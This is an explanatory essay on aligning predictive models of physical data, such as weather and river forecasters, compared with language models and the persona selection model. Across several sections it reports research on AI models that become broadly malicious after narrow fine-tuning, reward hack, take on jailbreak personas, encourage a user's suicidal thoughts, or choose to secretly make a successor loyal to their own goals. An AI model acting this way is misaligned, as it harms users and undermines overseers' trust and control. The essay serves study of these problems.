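# Aligning predictors of physical data that contain no characters to choose from

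## Predictors of text, predictors of physical data, and what makes either of them act

A predictor is a machine-learning model that outputs the likely missing or next part of its data. The large language models behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as predictors of text. Other predictors work on measurements of the physical world, such as air pressure over an ocean or the flow of a river after rain. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Some of the optimism about aligning language models rests on the fact that text, unlike physical measurements, has human authors. A model that predicts human writing well must in some way represent the people who write, including helpful and decent ones.

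### Prediction as a training task

A language model is trained on a large collection of documents, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the opening of a document, x, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the notation of *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a theoretical paper on what such training can recover, the model learns the conditional distribution p(y | x), where y is the next token. The last layer of the network produces one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

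The training loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a document reads "the river burst its banks" and the model gave "banks" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss across the whole collection, which produces a base model. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next token in the document.

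Little changes when a predictor is trained on measurements instead of words. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a small neural network for each of two American river basins. The input was a year of daily precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature. The output was the river's discharge on the last day of that year, and the training loss was the mean squared error, the average of (predicted − observed)². After training on fifteen years of records, the networks scored 0.76 and 0.72 on later years, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average discharge.

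DeepMind's weather model GraphCast was trained on 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. It predicts the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as input for the next to forecast several days ahead.

The two losses are more closely related than they look. Squared error is, up to constants, the negative log probability of the observed value under a bell curve of fixed width centred on the forecast. Minimizing either loss therefore trains a model to assign high probability to the observed data.

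### What a predictor has to infer

Good prediction often depends on something that the data never state. A latent variable is an unobserved factor that a predictor infers because it makes the data easier to predict. If c stands for the hidden factor, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x),

with the sum running over the possible values of c. In words: work out from the data so far which hidden factors are likely, predict under each of them, and weight the predictions accordingly. A trained network need not carry out this sum literally. It lowers its loss by coming close to the same answer.

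In text, the hidden factors include people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model completing a short story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David has been quietly pursuing the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows, what David wants, and what sort of author would be telling it. A speaker or agent that a model represents in this way is a character (also called a "persona" in the literature).

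Mood also helps predict text, because an angry writer and a contented one choose different words. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) recounts that researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, and altering these representations changes its output. The representations can help with prediction whether or not they amount to emotions in any fuller sense, which is disputed.

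A river predictor has to infer where last week's rain is now. It may be in the soil, in the snowpack or already out at sea, and tomorrow's flow depends on which. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained one network on 669 river catchments in Great Britain. Neither soil moisture nor snow depth was among its inputs or targets. They then fitted a simple linear regression from the network's internal memory to soil moisture and snow, and obtained good matches (R² above 0.8). The match held only when the memory and the data came from the same place and date. The soil data were another model's estimates, so the agreement is between two models, though the river network never had access to the other one. Kratzert and colleagues had earlier found a single memory cell that filled when precipitation fell in freezing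 weather and emptied as temperatures rose, much as a snowpack does.

In the atmosphere, the hidden factors are weather systems. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, broke GraphCast's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any one point. One feature is active around tropical cyclones, and turning it up or down made the predicted storms stronger or weaker. Two more features rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast's data contain no ice variable. For these two, the researchers showed only a correlation. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) reports a heatwave feature over western Europe and a cyclone feature in the western Pacific, again in a model whose internal features nobody had labelled.

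These names are human interpretations of the features, and they fit imperfectly. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) suppressed a GraphCast feature associated with convection, which reduced the predicted deepening of seven storms by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, against less than 0.1 for comparison features. That feature matters to the forecast, but so does another they found, which is tied to the model's own computational grid and has no recognisable physical meaning. Removing it raised the global error in one standard pressure measure by 19% at 48 hours. River models also have internal components that are hard to name. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), a model trained only on streamflow in a snow-dominated watershed developed internal stores that tracked satellite soil moisture better than they tracked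 snow. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) advises against reading such stores as literal snow and soil, so "soil moisture" inside a predictor means whatever plays the role of soil moisture in its predictions.

People may leave traces in physical records, but none of the data in this inventory are anyone's words. A predictor without characters is one trained on data that record physical quantities and have no author.

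### The rule and the things it simulates

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. A trained predictor can simulate a future by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adding that prediction to the data so far. janus distinguished the simulator, which is the learned rule, from the things it simulates. An accurate model of physics uses the same rule to simulate a rock rolling down a hillside and a fox chasing a rabbit, though only the fox has a goal. Asking whether the rule is more like the fox or the rock confuses the simulator with what it simulates.

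People easily confuse a language model with the characters it simulates, because those characters can talk. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a plain-language account of the essay, compares treating a language model as an agent bent on completing text to treating physics as an agent bent on obeying physical law. The same model produces threats when prompted for Darth Vader and romance when prompted for a romance novelist. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, restate the distinction with two prompts, for a persuasive speech about recycling and a description of a forest stream. Only the speech has a simulated speaker with an aim. They add that a text predictor does not serve the aims of the characters it simulates. It predicts enemies for a hero, though they are bad for the hero, because stories tend to contain enemies.

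janus meant the distinction to hold for any kind of data. Applied to GraphCast, it describes a simulator that carries storms, heat and perhaps ice, and no foxes. This is an account of what prediction training aims at, and a real network could fall short of it or contain something extra. Bereska and Gavves list among the risks that training might produce an internal optimisation process with goals of its own.

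### From prediction to action

A developer can turn a base model into a chat partner just by writing the opening of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", inserting the user's request, and having the model predict the Assistant's next turn. Post-training, the later stage that uses examples, feedback or reward, then makes the replies more helpful and less harmful. The Assistant is the character whose replies the model produces, and it is distinct from the model. Anthropic's *persona selection model* is the theory that post-training refines one character out of the many a base model can portray. According to its public summary, the user is talking to this character and not to the AI itself.

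So a chat model acts as soon as someone samples from it. The sampled text may be an apology, a recommendation or a refusal, or a command that deletes a file when a computer executes it. Nothing else has to turn the prediction into a choice, because the training data consisted of sentences that people had chosen to write. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, treats this as the central fact about language models in *Foom & Doom 2*. He argues that when a language model outputs a string that forms part of a competent plan, it does so almost entirely because humans would output that string in similar circumstances. The brain-like systems that he expects later would output the string because it serves a plan they have adopted, and they would have adopted that plan because of rewards.

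A forecast of 80 cubic metres per second for Thursday describes a river, and sampling the predictor again produces another description. A forecast leads to action when somebody uses it. Kratzert and colleagues name flood forecasting and the management of hydropower plants among the uses. An official might read the forecast and close a road. Engineers can also remove the official from the loop and connect the predictor to a planner, a procedure that searches over possible actions for those whose predicted results score best. The function that does the scoring is called the objective. It measures how good or bad the predicted outcome would be, whereas the training loss measures how wrong a prediction was. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the objective scores behaviour.

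### A reservoir with two gates

Suppose a reservoir at the head of a valley has two gates. One releases water into a river that runs past a village, and the other into a channel that crosses farmland. A predictor has learned from years of rain radar, river gauge readings and recorded gate positions. Given the last two days of data and a proposed schedule for the gates, it outputs the water level at each gauge for the next two days. A predictor of how a situation will change, often given a proposed action, is also called a world model.

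The planner tries out many schedules on the predictor, and the objective scores each result. A simple objective would be

J = w·H + A,

where H is the number of houses that the predicted levels would flood, A is the number of hectares of crop, and w says how many hectares one house counts for. The planner looks for the lowest J. A guardrail, a constraint or extra cost meant to rule out harmful actions whatever the task, might reject any schedule that puts the village gauge above the top of the riverbank. The operator, a person, sets w, watches the screen and can move the gates by hand. Scaffolding is the name for everything around the predictor that turns its predictions into actions, so it covers the planner, the objective, the guardrail and the operating rules.

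A storm arrives and the reservoir has to release water. The predictor forecasts that opening the river gate would flood 30 houses and no crops, and that opening the channel gate would flood 200 hectares of crops and no houses. The planner counts each house as w hectares and picks the gate with the lower score. With w = 4, the river gate scores 120 and the channel gate 200, so the planner floods the village. With w = 10, the river gate scores 300, so the planner floods the crops. The choice changes at a w of about 6.7, though the predictor's output is the same for every w.

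The obvious place to store a preference for sparing the village is the weight w. The preference could also be stored in the guardrail, which spares the village even at w = 4; in the planner's list of schedules, if someone left the river gate off it; or in the operator's habit of overriding the machine.

Suppose the predictor underestimates high water at the village and forecasts 15 flooded houses where 30 would flood. At w = 10, the river gate's penalty is now 150, less than the channel gate's, and the planner floods the village although its objective ranks the village first. A system's values, in the sense used here, are the ordering of outcomes that its behaviour favours, wherever in the system that ordering is stored. It is not obvious whether a consistent error of this kind counts as a value or only as a mistake.

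A chat model given the same dilemma would answer as the Assistant, a character based on a great deal of human writing about homes, harvests and what people owe each other. The reservoir predictor has only water-level data to draw on. Do the values of such a system come entirely from the objectives and machinery built around the predictor?

There are five main views on what could take the character's place. The first, held by Byrnes, is that nothing does, because the objective determines everything the AI does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that a superintelligent AI would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that was to its advantage, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. The second is that a written objective with well-made guardrails is enough. The third is that the predictor needs no values so long as it only answers questions and never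 chooses an action. The fourth is that a good enough model of a world with people in it will contain a representation of what those people value, which engineers could find and use as the objective. The fifth is that developers can add a character back, for instance by joining the physical predictor to a language model.

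## What choosing a helpful character does in a language model

The developers of a chat model can make it helpful without writing down what helpfulness is. They make a helpful speaker more probable than the alternatives. The sum over hidden factors that applies to any predictor shows how this could work, if c stands for the character who is speaking:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(y | x, c).

P(c | x) is now the probability that the speaker is character c, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character would continue the text with y. At the start of a conversation about code, the speaker might be an expert, a joker or a saboteur.

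In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues claim that post-training updates a distribution over characters that a language model learned in pretraining (the initial training on prediction). This distribution includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example pairs an input with a reply and shifts probability toward the hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that reply. The result is still a distribution, so a user's prompt can shift it again. To predict how the post-trained model will behave, it therefore helps to ask what the Assistant would do.

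The theory allows post-training to teach new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining data knows the syntax Claude uses to call software tools, so on this account post-training teaches the model that the Assistant is someone who knows it. The theory also doesn't imply that a network has separate parts for choosing characters and speaking as them. *R²A* (2026), a paper on getting language models to take on assigned personas, writes almost the same formula with an integral in place of the sum, and describes it as a decomposition of the model's behavior that need not match separate modules inside the model.

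### A worked example

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the Assistant. It is a careful helper with probability 0.90 and a saboteur with probability 0.10. When a user asks for an ordinary piece of code, the helper leaves a security hole in it 2% of the time and the saboteur 60% of the time. A developer now trains the model on one example in which the Assistant's code has a hole. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the saboteur becomes

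(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.060 / 0.078 ≈ 0.77.

A second example raises the probability of the saboteur to 0.99. Each example multiplies the odds on the saboteur by 30 (0.60 divided by 0.02), so two examples turn odds of nine to one against into a hundred to one in favour.

The change affects subjects that the training didn't cover. If the saboteur gives harmful medical advice half the time and the helper 1% of the time, the model would give it in about 6% of its answers before the training and about 50% after two examples of bad code.

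Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security, and both characters would write it equally often. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1, so the saboteur's probability stays at 0.10 however many examples the developer adds.

Actual training makes many small adjustments to a network's parameters, and two examples would not have such a large effect. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to equate fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with this kind of updating. But the arithmetic does predict that bad conduct in one narrow area should spread to others, and that it should spread less when the context gives an innocent reason for it. Experimenters can look for both effects.

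### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then recommended enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reproduced the effect in four openly available models. They trained some copies of each model on 5,400 questions and answers about medicine, law or security. The answers were subtly harmful, because the dataset's makers had filtered out the overtly harmful ones. Other copies were trained on good answers in the same fields.

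The researchers then asked every copy eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and had another language model grade the replies. Copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies between 17% and 35% of the time, while the rate for copies trained on good answers never exceeded 0.42%.

To test whether characters were involved, Vetter and colleagues split the models' internal activity into features, much as MacMillan and Ouellette did with GraphCast. The harmful training had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "jailbreak" personas, the uncensored characters that users ask a chatbot to play to get around its rules. It had weakened features for refusing requests and for being an assistant. The team then strengthened single features directly in the well-behaved copies, a technique called steering. In one model, strengthening a feature that responds to attempts to put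 the assistant into an "evil" mode raised the rate of misaligned replies to 62%, well above anything the training had produced. Only a fifth of the features they picked out had such an effect, but randomly chosen features had almost none.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier alignment training. The weakened refusal features fit this explanation as well as they fit the persona selection model. But another case, cited by Marks and colleagues, is harder to explain by erosion. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. A shift towards the kind of person who uses such names would produce these answers, whereas losing some safety training would not.

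In a comment on the essay by Marks and colleagues, one reader raised a more awkward objection: the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm and know little about security, the reader argued, so a model trained to write it should have come to simulate an incompetent Assistant. Suppose the careful helper has a probability of 0.60, an honest but careless programmer 0.35 and the saboteur 0.05, and their chances of writing insecure code are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.60 respectively. One example of insecure code then raises the careless programmer's probability to 0.81 and the saboteur's to only 0.14.

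That head start does not last. Each further example favours the saboteur over the careless programmer by 0.60 to 0.50, and by the eleventh example the saboteur is more likely. With thousands of examples, the outcome depends on whether a saboteur would write this particular code more often than a careless programmer would. One of the essay's authors made a similar argument in reply, saying that the vulnerabilities in the data looked egregious and appeared for no reason. The reader disagreed and pointed out that programmers make such mistakes every day. Neither had an independent estimate of what pretraining text implies about people who write code like this, so the insecure-code result supports the theory less firmly than the bird names do.

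The same reader said that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth more than explanations after the fact. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to making such predictions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They first measured how far each of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) moved a model's internal state from that of the default Assistant. They then fine-tuned 120 models, each on one of four behaviours under one of these prompts. The behaviours included flattering the user and working the word "goblin" into replies. The further a prompt had moved the model's state, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other, while behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

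*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also reports that the rate at which a trained persona appears in new settings can often be predicted from its rate in the training setting. The relationship is a straight line once both rates are converted to a scale based on the normal curve. Both results could hold even if the Bayesian formula were wrong, but they suggest that what spreads in fine-tuning is organised around something like a character, whose position researchers can measure beforehand.

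### Inoculation prompting

If a bad example does damage because of what it implies about the Assistant, a developer can reduce the damage by changing what the example implies. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a sentence to the training data. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally picked up both habits. When the researchers began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish" and removed that sentence for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

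They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, using datasets of insecure code, reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated), and harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on each dataset made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. Starting each training example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

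The formula also accounts for this, although it may sound like the opposite of giving an innocent reason. If the prompt alone gives the saboteur a probability of 0.99, a piece of insecure code raises it only to 0.9997. The example teaches the model almost nothing, and what it does teach concerns an Assistant that the prompt already described as evil. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that when the prompt makes the trait less surprising, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

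Two of their checks support this. For the insecure-code data, a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but did not mention the flaws in the code gave no protection. In another experiment, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

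The protection is incomplete. A model inoculated against the insecure-code data could still become broadly misaligned when given the test prompt "You write insecure code", although that prompt was not in its training data and contains no request for malice. Tan and colleagues call this mysterious. On the persona selection model, it might mean that the model could still take on the saboteur character and that a hint was enough to elicit it.

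### The same calculation with weather

The same arithmetic works when c is a weather regime instead of a person. Suppose a weather predictor assigns probability 0.90 to a settled regime and 0.10 to a stormy one. The chance that the pressure falls by 10 hectopascals in twelve hours is 0.02 in settled weather and 0.60 in stormy weather. One such fall raises the probability of the stormy regime to 0.77, and a second raises it to 0.99. The predictor will now forecast more wind and rain, even for places with no readings, just as the language model gave worse medical advice after learning to write bad code.

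The evidence has selected a kind of weather, stormy or settled. Neither kind is better behaved than the other, and neither contains a preference about whether a reservoir should flood a village or a wheat field. A developer could fine-tune the predictor on only mild summers, but it would then forecast mild summers, probably wrongly. Language models also contain hidden factors that aren't characters. A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues noted that base models can continue a series of financial market prices, which means simulating a process that isn't a person.

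A developer who works with physical data gives up several things, most obviously a ready concept of good behaviour. In a language model, the careful helper is already one of the hypotheses before post-training begins, learned from a great deal of writing by and about people who help others carefully. The language model's developer has to make that hypothesis more probable but does not have to construct it. In the reservoir case there is no such hypothesis, so somebody has to choose w.

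Without characters to choose from, the developer also loses human-like generalisation. People who are honest about medicine tend to be honest about money, and a language model learns this pattern from text about people. Teaching the Assistant good conduct in a few areas can therefore improve its conduct in areas the developer never thought of. But if engineers raise w so that the planner spares houses, the planner is no more likely to spare a campsite, because its objective counts only houses and hectares of crops.

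Predictors of physical data also can't be instructed in language. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. A developer can therefore change a language model's character by describing it. GraphCast takes in pressures, temperatures and winds, which can't express an instruction such as "be careful with people's homes".

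Finally, the developer loses inner features that correspond to familiar personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract a direction for a personality trait from a language model using only a description of the trait in ordinary words. Marks and colleagues expect this to help auditors, who would know what to look for if an assistant's dangerous behaviour comes from traits such as ambition or resentment. Researchers have found features for cyclones inside GraphCast, but they have no reason to expect one for resentment. If a planner that used GraphCast did something dangerous, the cause would probably not be a familiar psychological trait.

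Having no characters to choose from also has advantages. A predictor of physical data was not trained on text about villains, so neither bad fine-tuning nor prompting can make it act like one. The emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found depends on the same learned characters that make the helpful Assistant easy to produce.

### How much the characters carry

The losses are more serious the more an assistant's good behaviour comes from characters in the pretraining data. If post-training built the Assistant mostly from scratch, a developer might hope to do the same for a system that had never seen text.

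One way to investigate this is to find when the relevant representations form. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To obtain one, researchers have a model write some passages that show the trait and others that show its opposite, then subtract the average activity during the second set from the average during the first. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) did this at 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a language model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Base models do not reliably follow instructions to be evil, so the team described a character called Alex who intended to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex did with a neighbour's lost wallet.

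Usable vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherent sentences. When the researchers added these early vectors to the internal activity of the finished, post-trained model, it became more evil or more sycophantic, depending on the vector. The evil vector was close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the finished ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. Post-training evidently inherits these directions, though a direction for a single trait is much less than a whole character.

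Emotions show a similar pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotional content in the internal activity of base models as accurately as they can in their post-trained versions. Alignment training rearranged representations that the base models already had.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined where the Assistant lies among the characters a model can play. They asked three models to play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and recorded each model's average internal activity in each role. They then calculated the directions along which this activity differed most between roles. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to professional, helpful ones, and the default Assistant was very near the professional end. It was somewhere in the middle on the next nine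 directions.

One of the models, Gemma 2 27B, had a base version available, and its main directions were nearly identical to those of the post-trained model. This similarity is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the base model was processing role-play that the post-trained model had written. But steering a base model towards the Assistant end also made it favour human types such as consultants and coaches, so the base model already had characters that post-training could select.

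Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its character. They found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move the models away from the Assistant end of the axis. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's internal activity within its usual range along the axis reduced such behaviour.

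Other experiments change the characters and observe how the Assistant changes. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and from then on gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user was rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model fine-tuned only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations where the user was rude.

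Even unspoken preferences carried over. When the narration implied through body language that an adviser disliked spreadsheets, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, although the adviser in the stories had never complained and had given good help. The Assistant also learned more from characters who resembled it. In one dataset, helpful characters brought up bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters brought up crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit. It also adopted more from characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious universities.

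*Story Imprinting* suggests that these results may conflict with the persona selection model, because none of the stories was about an AI. A story about a vengeful human adviser should not make it more probable that the Assistant is a saboteur, and the polite conversations indicate that it did not. The other factor in the formula, P(y | x, c), seems to have changed instead. This is the model's expectation of what a helpful person does after an insult, and it applies to the Assistant because the Assistant counts as a helpful person. On that reading the theory survives, but the Assistant is less a separate character picked from a list than one whose behaviour depends on what the model learns about similar characters.

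The largest experiment of this kind varied the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most of the discussion of AI filtered out. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents described AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

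The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the two was misaligned, such as secretly making the model's successor loyal to the model's goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios held back from them |
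|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples made much more difference than the bad ones, and more than removing the discussion of AI. Most of the benefit remained when the documents came only in the last tenth of base-model training. All four models then went through identical post-training. With a prompt telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After post-training, even the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

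Tice and colleagues designed the questions to reveal what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. The model only chooses between two written options, which is very different from acting under pressure. The experiment is therefore a good test of the persona selection model but a weaker test of safety.

Text about a character may not be enough to change a model's behavior. Vetter and colleagues traced their misalignment features to a million web documents and found that the features responded most to stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same material did. The stories in *Story Imprinting* and the documents that Tice and colleagues added were also machine-written, so it remains unclear how much of the effect depends on the characters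 and how much on the form and phrasing of the text.

### What might be behind the character

All this evidence concerns what the Assistant is like, and leaves open whether the Assistant is the only thing in a chat model that has aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth", named after a fictional alien creature, in which the network has inscrutable goals of its own and plays the Assistant as long as doing so serves them. At the other extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own.

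Training might also produce something in between, a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would then be deceiving the user, even though no character in it is lying, because Bob really doesn't know who won.

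If the operating-system view were strictly true, the Assistant's preferences should not matter when the Assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message, which said the user would pose a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variations, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model it came from usually gave each side about 50%.

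A pure predictor would have no reason to predict that a coin will land in the Assistant's favor, so post-training had changed more than what the Assistant says. It is harder to establish what else had changed. The network might have acquired preferences of its own (the "shoggoth" view), the Assistant's traits might be affecting everything the model writes, or the model might have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. As evidence against the shoggoth view, Marks and colleagues observe that post-trained models usually behave like base models when the chat format is missing. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

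Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, think language models resemble human characters only superficially. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She does this without getting drunk, which would make her worse at the job because she might confuse one drunk with another. People can predict an angry friend by becoming a little angry themselves, since their brains are built alike. A language model starts out with nothing in common with the people it predicts, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to predict them some other way. They say an AI trained only on humanity's kindest words would be giving a performance.

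Much of this is compatible with the persona selection model, which also distinguishes the network from the character. An operating system running a drunk character is not drunk, and neither is an actress playing one. The disagreement is over what the network does when it is not simply performing. An actress has aims outside the theatre that could lead her to walk off the stage, but the argument about drunks does not establish whether a trained network has anything similar. The steering experiments show that representations of character control much of what present models do, but they cannot show that this would continue in a system under much stronger pressure to achieve results.

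That pressure is growing because developers are using more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why characters might still control a model's behavior. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, and the second is that reusing a character is an easy way for a network to fit the training. They admit that the evidence for the first is mixed. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Networks that have never seen a human game can also become superhuman at Go through reinforcement learning alone, and their pursuit of victory doesn't come from a character in anyone's writing.

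A reader of the essay pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training on long and difficult tasks gradually distorts an honest assistant. The assistant still calls itself honest but no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. One co-author compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share a common origin but became very different. The Assistant might likewise develop until it no longer resembles any character in the data.

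Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that developers can resist this. A model they trained by reinforcement learning came to reward hack in 42–55% of cases. When they repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the original persona's way of responding, reward hacking fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The penalty needs an acceptable persona to preserve, and a predictor without characters has none.

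Marks and colleagues say that the persona selection model did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether this will last. One of their concerns is that AI assistants could become less like characters if developers trained them to handle kinds of data that humans have no sense for, such as industrial sensor readings or genomes, or to run equipment in hundreds of factories directly. They add that even such an assistant might draw on what people have written about earlier AI systems. This applies to a language model given sensor data late in training, but not to a predictor trained on sensor data from the start, because its training data includes no writing about AI systems or people.

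## The view that nothing replaces the character and the objective decides everything

An AI that runs a company for years, or invents a new science, has to take a long series of actions that work, and random actions would almost never do so. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes claims that only two explanations for such success work in practice.

A model can act by imitation, learning to predict what a skilled person would do and then doing it. A system can also search for actions that lead to a particular result, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Planners do this, and reinforcement learning does it more slowly, by repeating actions that earned a reward.

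Applied to a predictor of physical data, his argument runs as follows:

1. If an AI reliably achieves difficult things, something explains how it finds the right actions.
2. The explanation is either that it imitates people or that it searches for actions that reach a goal.
3. An AI that imitates people picks up their restraint along with their skill.
4. An AI that searches restrains itself only where its objective tells it to.
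5. A predictor of physical data has nobody to imitate.
6. Therefore, any skill in action that engineers build on such a predictor comes from search, and any restraint comes from the objective.

The first four steps are Byrnes's own, and the last two apply them to this case. Early in 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that "sociopath" is an intuition he finds useful rather than a technical term. It describes a system, not necessarily a malicious one, that gives other people's interests no weight for their own sake.

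### Why watching people is not enough

Byrnes thinks imitation in language models is stranger than it looks. In pretraining, a model that observes the letter "a" in some context becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. He calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" in *Foom & Doom 2*, and says that nothing in a brain works this way. When people hear a sentence, they learn to predict sounds, but to repeat it they have to move their mouths, and they do that only if they want to.

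A system without this shortcut could observe people all day and acquire none of their values. Byrnes imagines seeing a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing gets it, but this is a reason for the observer to queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Similarly, seeing water go over a cliff doesn't make anyone want to jump. Nearly all of a river predictor's data describes physical events like the waterfall. The predictor could learn from ten years of gauge readings exactly when the village floods, without learning that flooding a village is bad.

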